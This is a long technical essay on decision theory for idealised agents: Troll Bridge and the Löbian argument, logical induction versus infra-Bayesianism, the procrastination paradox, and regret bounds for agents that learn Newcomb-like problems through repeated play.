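If Omega also foresees the experiments, the agent never takes both boxes when the first is full, because Omega leaves the first box empty on any day when the agent would do so. Bets on what the agent would earn by taking both are therefore always void, and the logical induction criterion does not determine their price. If the price happens to be below $1,000,000, the agent takes only the full box and gets $1,000,000. If the price instead reflects the simple theorem that the two boxes together contain $1,001,000, the agent prefers both, and Omega usually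 leaves the first box empty. Logical consistency protected the agent from a false price in the choice between $5 and $10, but here it leads to an accurate price that costs the agent almost all the money it could have won.

Demski's scheme of using early prices to choose a whole policy would avoid this, as in XOR blackmail, provided those prices already reflected how Omega responds to policies.

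## Troll Bridge and what each theory can represent

With transparent boxes, an accurate price can lead an LIDT agent to miss almost everything it could have won, and in Troll Bridge a valid proof leads to a similarly bad outcome. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying result, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Staying off the bridge is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

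In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and these axioms lead to a contradiction.

| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent stays | 0 | 0 |

Most people believe that arithmetic is consistent, so the agent could apparently just cross and collect 10.

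### The Löbian argument

Demski's first agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if the agent crosses, its utility is 10" and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. If it finds no such proof, it stays.

The argument that this agent stays uses Löb's theorem, which says that a system such as arithmetic proves "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it also proves X. To show that X is provable, it is therefore enough to prove within the system that X is true if it is provable.

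Let X be "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that X is provable.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses. Given how its program works, it must have found a proof that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. Arithmetic now proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. But it can also retrace the agent's search, and so proves that the agent does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
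4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.

Steps 2 to 4 show that X is true if it is provable. All of this reasoning can take place within arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent finds the proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays. (Demski's original proof made the two assumptions in the opposite order. A commenter pointed out that Löb's theorem does not generally work inside another assumption.)

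A consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can never establish that the bridge is safe. Demski therefore finds its refusal to cross understandable. Oddly, though, the agent proves that crossing would cause an explosion rather than staying uncertain, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### An agent that can take risks

An agent that weighs probabilities should do better. Demski's second agent assigns probability one to every provable sentence and takes the action with the highest expected utility, staying if there is a tie. It also follows a version of the chicken rule: if it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

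Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

The agent refuses to cross however small the damage from an explosion. If an explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only 0.000001 and the agent gave it a 1 per cent chance, crossing would be worth about 9.9. But the proof makes the agent certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001. The agent cannot safely drop the chicken rule either, because false statements about actions it does not take could then mislead it.

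One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, at least for the agent that needs proofs. If crossing requires a proof that it is safe, and only an inconsistent system could supply one, then crossing is a sign of inconsistency. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that the sacrifice would fail, because only poor players endanger their queens and a poor player would bungle the next moves.

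Demski later conceded that a move that looks bad on independent grounds can be a sign of worse moves to come. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad because the player expects mistakes to follow it. Demski thinks the second agent reasons in this circular way, since it had no prior reason to consider crossing foolish and could have accepted the risk.

### What a logical inductor does

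Occasional experiments do not obviously help an agent learn that the bridge is safe, because crossing at random is also a bad reason to cross. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, a similar Löbian argument applies. Demski claims that an exploring LIDT agent may cross successfully for a long time, earning a payoff of 10 each day, until it finds the proof and stops. *Troll Bridge* does not include the derivation.

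Appel examined the claim in *Passing Troll Bridge*, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. Appel concluded that an inductor whose prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears probably stops crossing. The standard construction also appears able to fail, because it scales back a trade only if the trade could lose more than the trader's budget in some world that agrees with the published theorems. A trader that buys a proved sentence cannot lose in any of those worlds, so it can buy any number of shares.

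Suppose a proof appears that crossing leads to an explosion. Even a trader with little money can then bet enough to overwhelm the rest of the market, so the agent comes to believe that crossing leads to an explosion and stops crossing deliberately. It then crosses only as an experiment, and these crossings do end in explosions. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, which is the condition for applying Löb's theorem.

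The same loophole affects the choice between $5 and $10. If a proof appears that taking $10 yields $10, a poor trader can outbid the wealthy trader that was supposed to keep the agent away from the $10 forever. Appel concluded that this invalidates the usual argument that different logical inductors can settle on different choices, but suspected that the order in which proofs appear could still lead an inductor to either one.

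Appel gets the agent across the bridge by limiting the number of shares a trader can buy, even of a proved sentence, so that a proof no longer guarantees belief. The market then starts with a wealthy trader that buys claims on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends its whole budget by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing is worth more than 0.5, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against it lose money on average, because the claims they sell it for at most 51 cents nearly always pay $1.

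This argument assumes that news of safe crossings does not arrive systematically later than news of explosions. It also assumes, without proof, that the opponents will almost certainly never become as rich as a trader that starts with far more money. The modified market is not technically a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can profit from how slowly it accepts proofs. Appel found that it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved, but called the solution "horribly hacky".

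In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that the solution depends on the market being slow to believe proofs. Traders can make a riskless profit by buying a proved sentence for less than $1, so every principle for improving beliefs favours raising its price to $1. That would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decision much worse.

### Estimates that proofs do not control

Another reader suggested that the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, but the agent's beliefs take a long time to become reliable. An agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof would probably have unreliable beliefs about everything else.

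Demski proposes giving the agent a separate estimate of what each action would cause. Demski had argued that a bookmaker can exploit such an estimate if it differs from the expectation conditional on the action, so the two must agree in situations that actually arise. They may differ in hypothetical situations, such as the one assumed at the start of the Löbian argument.

Suppose the conditional expectation and the separate estimate for crossing are both 10. Now assume, for the sake of argument, that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. This lowers the conditional expectation, but the separate estimate need not fall. The agent may therefore still cross because it expects 10, which is a good reason, and the troll leaves the bridge alone. The assumption no longer implies that crossing is harmful, so Löb's theorem does not apply and there is no proof that crossing yields −10. Both numbers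 then stay at 10, and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

A troll could punish any agent whose separate estimate would differ from its conditional expectation. Demski considers this an unfair test, because it would punish every agent that does not reason like an evidential one, and evidential agents do not cross anyway. It is harder to explain why the two numbers would agree in practice if no rule forces them to. Demski had not constructed such an agent, but one idea was to use conditional bets whose prices do not automatically follow proofs, so that a long record of safe crossings could outweigh a proof that crossing is harmful.

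### The infra-Bayesian version

Appel's 2020 infra-Bayesian version of Troll Bridge puts a randomiser between the agent's intention and its action. The agent knows what it intended to do, but the randomiser occasionally makes it do the opposite. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses when it intended not to.

Suppose the randomiser reverses 1 per cent of intentions. An agent that intends to cross gets 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 on average. An agent that intends to stay gets 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1, because it sometimes crosses by accident. The agent therefore intends to cross.

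This correctly solves an easier problem. The troll's rule no longer refers to proofs or consistency, and the agent's hypothesis already includes the fact that deliberate crossings are safe, so the Löbian argument cannot start.

Demski's tests for a genuine Troll Bridge support this assessment. The problem must stop the agent from crossing whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could simply cross. With an ordinary reinforcement learner, the problem fails the first test. A learner that initially expects crossing to be good crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing, even if the troll punishes its experiments. The troll could prevent this by also punishing every agent without a record of safe crossings, since no agent could then build one, but then the learner would be right not to cross.

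The original rule can also form part of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, if the agent treats the consistency of arithmetic as an unknown fact that Murphy may choose within limits. The guaranteed values are then as follows:

| Chance that arithmetic is consistent | Crossing guarantees | Staying guarantees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | Cross |
| At least 0.9 | 8 | 0 | Cross |
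| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | −10 | 0 | Stay |

In the first two rows, the agent weighs the risk as Demski thinks it should. In the last row, it would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, like the agent that believed the Löbian proof. But here the agent refuses because of a particular hypothesis, and an agent with a different hypothesis would cross. This version therefore fails Demski's first test too.

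### Does an agent need to respect logic?

In 2021, Demski concluded more generally from such examples that infra-Bayesian agents do not "respect logic", and saw no clear way to make them do so. An agent respects logic if it gives probability one to sentences it can prove within some length limit, or probability zero to sentences it can refute. Infra-Bayesian agents might therefore cross the bridge without showing why an agent that reasons logically should cross.

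In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it does not respect logic. Demski had none, did not expect to find one, and thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to fail.

Demski objected that a guarantee about an agent's total reward does not explain how the agent's logical reasoning avoids the Löbian trap. A very capable learning agent presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, even if logic is not part of its learning algorithm. Demski did not claim that AI alignment probably depends on explaining this, but considered the question important for anyone who studies how agents should reason about actions they might not take. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian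 version of modal logic, which can express statements about provability, but did not know what would result.

Kosoy also questioned logical induction's standard for beliefs, asking why it should matter whether traders could exploit the agent's prices if its environment offers no such trades. Kosoy holds that good beliefs are valuable because they lead to good actions, and that a standard for beliefs should therefore follow from a standard for actions.

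Demski accepted that this was a weakness and said that a formal link to practical success would be valuable. Demski defended the criterion by pointing out that arguments about exploitable bets keep leading to properties that seem desirable for other reasons. The many results that Garrabrant and colleagues derived from their criterion support this. But Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes supports Kosoy, since an LIDT agent's prices can satisfy the criterion there while the agent earns $1,000 a day instead of $1,000,000. Immunity to traders is therefore not enough for good decisions, and neither Demski nor Kosoy identified a decision that requires it.

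### Pressing a button some day

A goal without a deadline is Demski's best example of something that logical induction can represent and infra-Bayesianism cannot. The example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which there is one agent for each day, without end, and each can press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses unless it can prove that a later agent will.

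Suppose each agent trusts the proofs of the next. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way, someone will press it, so today's agent does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the error to the endless series of logical systems, each of which treats the next as sound.

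Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories. If every theory in such a series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next theory sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, "someone presses the button on day n" can be true for one of these extra numbers, even though nobody presses it on any actual day.

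The paradox does not depend on proofs. In a version with reflective oracles, each agent presses the button unless the oracle reports a positive chance that a later agent will press it. The oracle can consistently report a positive chance to every agent, and then nobody presses it.

Demski argued that LIDT avoids the paradox. Let the agent's utility be 1 if it presses the button on some day and 0 otherwise, and suppose that it never presses. The sentence "the agent never presses the button" is then true, so the deductive process never refutes it, and its probability cannot fall to zero in the limit. Suppose that probability settles at 0.02. The inductor also learns that the agent does not press on any given day, so the expected utility of waiting approaches 0.98. Pressing today has an expected utility close to 1, so the agent would press the button, which contradicts the assumption.

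The weak point is the agent's estimate of the value of pressing. If the agent never presses, the price of "the agent presses today" tends towards zero, and expectations conditional on pressing can be badly wrong. Prices that were logically consistent every day would solve this, because "the agent presses today" implies "the agent presses some day". Endless exploration would also solve it, but trivially, since the agent would eventually press the button as an experiment. Kosoy said that a rigorous theorem about such problems would be interesting. Demski also considered an agent that has other things to gain by waiting, and thought it would probably press the button eventually, but had not proved this.

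Infra-Bayesian regret bounds do not cover this goal, because they require the distant future to count for little. Under this goal, two histories with no press in the first million days can still differ by the full utility of 1. A discounted substitute is easy to handle. Suppose the agent earns a reward every day after it presses the button, and each day's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the previous day's. Waiting 100 days then reduces the total from 1 to about 0.37, so the agent presses at once.

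Kosoy doubted that the original goal is sensible, and was sceptical of any utility function that depends on an unlimited search through the future. Demski thought human values might have this form. They may be whatever people would endorse at the end of an endless process of reflection, and it might be impossible for a program to compute that endpoint, even if it could approach it by repeatedly revising its guesses. Kosoy put less weight on claims about human values than on general arguments about rational agents. If the best theory of rationality restricted the possible utility functions, Kosoy would try to describe human values within those limits. A theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would change Kosoy's mind, but Demski agreed that logical induction is not such a theory.

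The paradox also matters for AI systems that build successors, since each system in a long series may have to trust the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Armstrong's observation that the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that need proofs does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory. Troll Bridge shows that agents that reason with probabilities are still vulnerable to some Löbian arguments, because a proof can push a probability to zero or one.

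### A market with two prices

Demski sees the two theories as generalising Bayesian reasoning in different directions. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a Bayesian's precise probabilities with sets but keeps a fixed update rule. Logical induction keeps the precise probabilities and lets trading change them instead of a fixed rule, which Demski calls radical probabilism. Demski suspects a broader theory could include both generalisations.

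Demski suggested a market with a gap between its buying and selling prices. A credal set can produce such a gap. With the partly known urn, where the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a cautious agent will pay at most $30 for a bet that pays $100 on red and will sell that bet only for $70 or more. In a combined theory, the market might post two prices for each sentence instead of one, and both could move as traders won and lost money.

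Demski did not know what mathematical form this would take. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster had already combined a market with convex sets, but gamblers used the sets as models for their bets, and the market still posted one price. A unified theory would also have to specify how an agent should act on the two prices and establish whether a guarantee about traders could lead to a bound on regret.

Kosoy preferred to get the benefits of radical probabilism through Turing reinforcement learning, which treats the results of computations as observations. An infra-Bayesian agent could then run another reasoner as a program and learn when to trust its output. Kosoy was fairly confident that this could reproduce an agent that combined both theories. But an agent that treated every reasoner as a black box would need too much data and computation, so Kosoy would also give the hypotheses some visible structure.

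### Infra-Bayesian logic

Kosoy has also proposed a logic based on infra-Bayesian beliefs, in which each sentence stands for a set of contributions. "A and B" is the intersection of the sets for A and B, and "A or B" is the smallest convex set that contains both. In its simplest form, the logic has no "not" and no "if … then".

Some familiar laws fail in it, including the distributive law, which in ordinary logic makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Let A mean that a coin is fair, B that it certainly lands heads, and C that it certainly lands tails. "B or C" allows every possible bias, so "A and (B or C)" is the same as A, which allows a fair coin with a total mass of 1. But "A and B" allows only heads and "A and C" only tails, each with a mass of at most one half. Joining these with "or" gives a set in which no contribution has a total mass above one half.

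The logic is mainly for describing hypotheses. A few sentences can specify the states and transitions of a supra-POMDP, and an agent could give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. This would give an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and favours the simple ones.

The most detailed attempt is *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which harfe and Yegreg published in July 2023. They could not find a satisfactory meaning for the higher-order version, in which sentences can also refer to properties as objects. One obstacle is that the theory requires operations like "and" to be continuous, but the result of "and" can change abruptly. For example, a sentence that puts a particle exactly at position 0 contradicts one that puts it exactly at position d for every positive d, however small, but the two agree completely when d is 0. This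 problem disappears for finite sets of outcomes. The first-order version works on finite sets and can express all the decision processes they use as examples.

Kosoy also considered a narrower class of beliefs, each of which is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy certain linear equations. Kosoy conjectures that a program could quickly check whether a set of simple sentences about such beliefs is consistent, whereas the same task in classical logic is believed to be intractable. *Infra Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the theory, lists a February 2023 research sprint by Yegreg on a related "non-unitary quantum logic".

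None of this makes an infra-Bayesian agent respect logic in Demski's sense. The logic gives the agent a language for hypotheses about its environment, but does not require it to assign probability one to the theorems it can prove about its own program. The 2025 entries in *Infra Bayesianism* include Gelb's work on Newcomb-like problems and a post by Cole Wyeth that connects imprecise probability with semimeasures, which are measures with missing mass. No published work up to late 2026 seems to give the market two prices or analyse Troll Bridge in infra-Bayesian modal logic.

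## Learning Newcomb's problem by repetition

In every infra-Bayesian calculation so far, the agent has started with a correct hypothesis about the predictor, Omega. An agent without one has to play many times and infer Omega's behavior from its winnings. Whether it learns to take one box depends on how it measures its mistakes.

In Aryal and colleagues' version, the first box holds $10 if Omega predicts that the agent will take only that box, and the second always holds $1.

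| | Omega predicted the first box only | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first box only | $10 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $11 | $1 |

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose Omega always predicts correctly. An agent's regret, as learning theorists usually define it for problems with an adversary, is how much more the best fixed action would have earned against the same box contents. An agent that always takes only the first box finds it full and earns $10 a round. Taking both would have earned $11, so its regret is $1 a round. An agent that always takes both finds the first box empty and earns $1 a round. Taking only the empty box would have earned nothing, so its regret is zero. More generally, an agent that takes only the first box in a fraction p of rounds earns an average of 1 + 9p dollars a round and has an average regret of p dollars, so reducing its regret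 always reduces its income.

Infra-Bayesian regret compares whole policies under a hypothesis, so Omega's prediction changes along with the policy. The best policy earns $10 a round, and the order is reversed:

| Share of rounds with one box | Income per round | Regret against fixed contents | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Half | $5.50 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
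| None | $1.00 | $0 | $9.00 |

The $11 that the one-boxer seems to have missed was never available, because Omega would have left the box empty for an agent that took both. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives another reason to avoid the fixed-action benchmark. In some sequential problems with an adversary, the unavoidable regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. Comparing guaranteed values avoids this impossibility result.

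### Learnable hypotheses and traps

Each round's reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent gives each round γ times the weight of the round before, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The same family has to work for every hypothesis because the agent does not know which one holds.

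A class of two hypotheses shows what this requires. Under the first, Omega always predicts correctly, so taking one box guarantees $10. Under the second, the first box may be full or empty in any pattern, so the best guarantee is the $1 from taking both. An agent can learn both hypotheses by taking one box until it turns out to be empty, then taking both boxes forever. Under the first hypothesis, the agent never finds an empty box, so it has no regret. Under the second, the worst Murphy can do is leave the box empty in the first round, which costs the agent $1 once. If γ is 0.999, that is a tenth of a cent per round.

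Both hypotheses are true of a real Omega, since the second rules nothing out. The agent still earns $10 a round because low regret on a true hypothesis means earning at least roughly what that hypothesis guarantees. This applies to every true hypothesis, including the most optimistic one.

Other classes are not learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, Omega never fills the box again if the agent takes both boxes in the first round. Under another, Omega never fills it again if the agent takes only one box in the first round. Otherwise Omega predicts correctly. Whatever the agent does first, under one of the hypotheses it then gets $1 a round instead of $10. If it tosses a coin, it loses an average of $4.50 a round under both. This loss lasts forever, so it does not vanish as γ approaches 1. A mistake of this kind is called a trap. A learnable class may contain traps, but the agent must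 be able to avoid them before it knows which hypothesis is true.

Kosoy and Appel proved in 2020 that an agent facing a learnable class does not need a special learning rule. It can give every hypothesis a positive prior weight and follow the policy with the highest guaranteed value under that prior. The proof is short. Under a prior with weights ζᵢ, the value of a policy is the weighted average of its guaranteed values, because Murphy chooses the worst case separately within each hypothesis. The policy π* that maximises this average also minimises the weighted average of the regrets Rᵢ, since the two averages differ only in sign and by a constant. Now let π be a policy from the family that learns the class. Regrets are never negative, so for any hypothesis j,

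ζⱼRⱼ(π*) ≤ Σᵢ ζᵢRᵢ(π*) ≤ Σᵢ ζᵢRᵢ(π).

The right-hand side tends to zero as γ approaches 1, and dividing by ζⱼ shows that Rⱼ(π*) does too. (If there are infinitely many hypotheses, all but finitely many have a negligible total weight, and none of them can contribute a regret above 1.)

The theorem applies to belief functions, so it covers hypotheses about predictors. But it does not establish which classes of hypotheses are learnable, and it gives only a loose bound on how fast the agent learns. If the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.1 and the learning policy has a regret of 0.01 on every hypothesis, the agent's regret on the correct one is at most 0.1. If the weight is one in a million, the same calculation gives no useful bound.

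### Treating hypotheses as slot machines

Traps disappear if time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them, because a mistake then affects at most one episode. With finitely many hypotheses, the agent can treat each as an arm of a slot machine, where pulling arm j means following the best policy for hypothesis j for one episode.

The agent can then learn with an algorithm for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, which gives each arm a weight and draws arms at random according to the weights. When an arm yields a reward, its weight rises, and it rises more if the agent seldom draws that arm, to compensate for its having fewer chances. As Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the best attainable regret for K arms and N rounds is of order √(KN). If hypothesis j is true, arm j earns at least its guaranteed value in every episode. The best arm in hindsight does at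 least as well, so the agent's average shortfall from that value is at most of order √(K/N), which tends to zero as N grows.

In Newcomb's problem, what the algorithm learns depends on what Omega knows. Let the two arms be "one box" and "both boxes". If Omega knows which arm the agent has drawn, the arms pay $10 and $1, and the algorithm learns to take one box. If Omega knows only the probabilities, the contents of the box don't depend on the draw, so taking both pays $1 more in every round and the same algorithm learns to take both. The argument for learning fails in this case because Omega's choice depends on how likely the agent was to take both, so the hypothesis no longer guarantees $10 for a single episode of taking one box.

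The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied have the same problem, since they can settle only on ratifiable policies. If Omega responds only to the probabilities, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here.

Such a learner may never settle on a choice. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits in whichever of two cities it expects the agent to visit. A learner that usually goes to Damascus meets Death there and finds on its rare trips to Aleppo that it is safer. Once the learner switches to Aleppo, Death expects it there, and Damascus looks safer. Aryal and colleagues report that their program chooses optimally here because it compares whole policies, including randomised ones.

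Using whole policies as arms also helps when the agent is rewarded in a situation where it has no choice to make. If each episode of counterfactual mugging consists of one coin toss and whatever follows, the arm "pay on heads" earns $4,950 on average and "refuse" earns nothing, so the agent learns to pay, unlike the LIDT agent.

The transparent-box problem with a perfect Omega works similarly. The agent has four arms, one for each policy, and the two policies that one-box when the box is full earn the large prize every time. The agent learns what each policy earns by trying it, so false predictions can't interfere. In both problems, Omega must respond to the policy drawn for that episode, and the agent must follow that policy after seeing the coin or the box.

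### Bandits with credal sets

Exp3 becomes useless when there are too many arms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* allows infinitely many arms if the hypotheses have a simple structure. Each hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of outcomes, and Murphy may choose again from that set in every round, after seeing the agent's past and the arm it has just chosen.

Kosoy illustrates this with a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow known formulas whose constants vary from patient to patient. The third is too poorly understood to predict. The doctor can learn the constants and choose the doses with the best guaranteed result, however the third symptom changes.

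The regret bounds rest on four assumptions:

- A credal set restricts only the average outcome, so any distribution with a permitted average belongs to it.
- Linear equations define the permitted averages.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does.
- A finite list of unknown numbers identifies each hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

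The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data and acts on the most optimistic one. It pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it shrink the set substantially, then discards the hypotheses that no longer fit. Optimism is useful because the agent either receives the high reward it expected or learns that the hypothesis was wrong.

The agent's regret after N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If there is a positive gap, it grows only like ln N. A positive gap means, roughly, that whenever a hypothesis would lead the agent to pull the wrong arm, that arm's outcomes differ from the hypothesis's predictions by at least a fixed amount.

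Kosoy's thesis does not discuss predictors, but Newcomb's problem with an unknown accuracy α fits its assumptions. The first box is full with probability α if the agent takes one box and 1 − α if it takes both. As before, taking one box is better if α exceeds 0.55, so the agent has to learn whether it does. If α can take any value near 0.55, there is no gap and the √N bound applies. If the agent knows that Omega either guesses at random or is right at least 60 per cent of the time, there is a gap, and regret grows only logarithmically.

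The algorithm is deterministic, so an Omega that simulates it can know the arm before filling the box, as the setting allows. The agent can also learn about an Omega that reads probabilities, if each arm is a probability p of taking one box. For any given p, the chance that Omega predicts one box in Aryal and colleagues' version is linear in α, so the assumptions still hold. The agent compares the full consequences of different probabilities and learns to take one box whenever α exceeds 0.55. But it must be told in advance how Omega's predictions depend on p and α, and it learns only the value of α.

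Hypotheses made of inequalities, such as "taking one box pays at least $9 on average", are much harder to learn, and the second assumption excludes them. Kosoy constructs problems in which the credal sets come arbitrarily close to being defined by inequalities, and proves that regret must then grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. The exponent is 0.8 when D is 11 and 0.98 when D is 101. Regret proportional to N would mean no learning, so in high dimensions an agent may learn very little from any realistic amount of experience.

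### Regret bounds from a betting market

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure from the general setting, so a model can be any rule that assigns a closed convex set of outcome distributions to each decision. Their analysis relies on the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much an agent can lose because it cannot yet tell some models apart.

Suppose the agent has a forecast of the outcome of each decision. A model is close to the forecast if, for the decisions the agent is likely to make, the model allows some distribution within a small distance ε of the forecast. The coefficient, dec(ε), is roughly the largest regret the agent can have under a close model if it chooses its decisions as well as possible. It is small if the agent can always either earn nearly as much as the model guarantees or make a decision that would show that the model is false.

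After T rounds, regret is at most

2T·dec(ε) + a + 2Tδ, with ε = √(b/T).

Here b limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's forecasts, and a limits how far the forecasts overstate its rewards. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The forecasts come from a prediction market. Appel and Kosoy cite logical induction as one of the inspirations for this idea. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the forecasts keep departing from it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This prevents any bettor from profiting forever, which limits how inaccurate the forecasts can be.

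An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market forecasts too much reward. Suppose a true model implies that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The model's bettor cannot profit, because the forecast is consistent with the model, but the pessimistic bettor can, and this corrects the agent's excess optimism.

For a finite list of M models, b is at most ln(2M/δ), and a is at most √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). With 100 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the last two terms of the bound add up to about 670, or 0.067 per round. The first term depends on the problem.

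Here a guarantee about bettors leads to a bound on regret, which the logical induction criterion does not provide. One reason is that the bets concern what the agent will observe after the decision it actually makes, and they settle every round. Another is that the algorithm chooses decisions so that a false model either adds little regret or is shown to be false by what the agent observes.

Appel and Kosoy work out two special cases: the linear setting of the 2024 thesis, and a robust Markov decision process in which the agent sees the current state and Murphy picks each transition from a set. In the table below, Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and W is the number of equations for each arm. R measures how the hypotheses are scaled, and s measures how sharply their equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and terms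 that do not grow with N.

| Source and setting | Regret after N rounds or episodes |
|---|---|
| Kosoy, linear imprecise bandits | R·Z²·W^(5/6)·√N / s |
| Kosoy, the same with a gap g | R²·Z⁴·W^(5/3)·ln N / (s²g) |
| Appel and Kosoy, linear imprecise bandits | R·Z·√(WN) / s |
| Appel and Kosoy, robust decision process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode | H·√(S³AN) |

The last bound improves on an earlier one that grew like N^(2/3), but it requires limits on the total reward per episode. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bound is about 447√N if the omitted factors are close to 1, so it guarantees average regret below 0.1 only after about 20 million episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve √N regret.

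Appel and Kosoy also identify when learning at a reasonable rate is impossible. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^α for any fixed α < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and good forecasts are possible, their algorithm achieves such a bound for some α < 1.

### Which predictors the bounds cover

Neither work analyses Newcomb's problem, but Appel and Kosoy's general framework includes an Omega that reads the agent's policy for the current episode. In that framework, a decision can be a whole policy for one episode, and a model can assign any convex set of outcomes to each policy, which makes it a belief function for a single episode. The paper does not calculate the decision-estimation coefficient for a class of such models, which would be needed to get a definite rate. If the agent has only a few policies,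 the simpler bandit argument gives a √N bound.

The bound for robust decision processes requires visible states and complete probability distributions, so it doesn't apply to Gelb's supra-POMDPs, which have hidden predictions and missing probability mass. No published regret bound seems to cover an agent that learns through such a model.

Predictions that extend beyond the current episode are harder still. Suppose Omega fills the box in each round only if the agent will take one box in the next round. Always taking one box would earn $10 a round. But if each round is a separate episode, no hypothesis can express the link between the box in one round and the choice in the next. The agent's current choice does not affect the current box, so taking both guarantees $1 and taking one guarantees nothing. An agent that learns to maximize its guaranteed payoff therefore takes both boxes every round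 and earns $1 each time.

Longer episodes solve most of this problem. With blocks of ten rounds, the agent can learn that its choice in each of rounds 2 to 10 determines what it finds in the round before. The plan with the best guaranteed payoff is to take both boxes in round 1, where the choice lowers only the previous block's earnings, and one box in the other nine rounds. The agent earns $11 in the first round, $10 in each of the next eight and nothing in the last, a total of $91 out of a possible $100. But ten choices between two actions produce 1,024 possible sequences, so the agent has many more arms to try.

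### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues showed that a program can carry out infra-Bayesian updating and choice, at least in small problems without a changing state. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of infinitely many measures, but only the corners of the set can determine the worst case, so the program stores just those. The update is linear and never creates new corners. When the belief has a single corner, the program behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as tests on four ordinary bandit problems confirmed.

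The program knows the payoffs and Omega's accuracy from the start in Newcomb's problem, so its success there is evidence only about its choice rule. It does not show whether the program could learn how Omega behaves through repetition.

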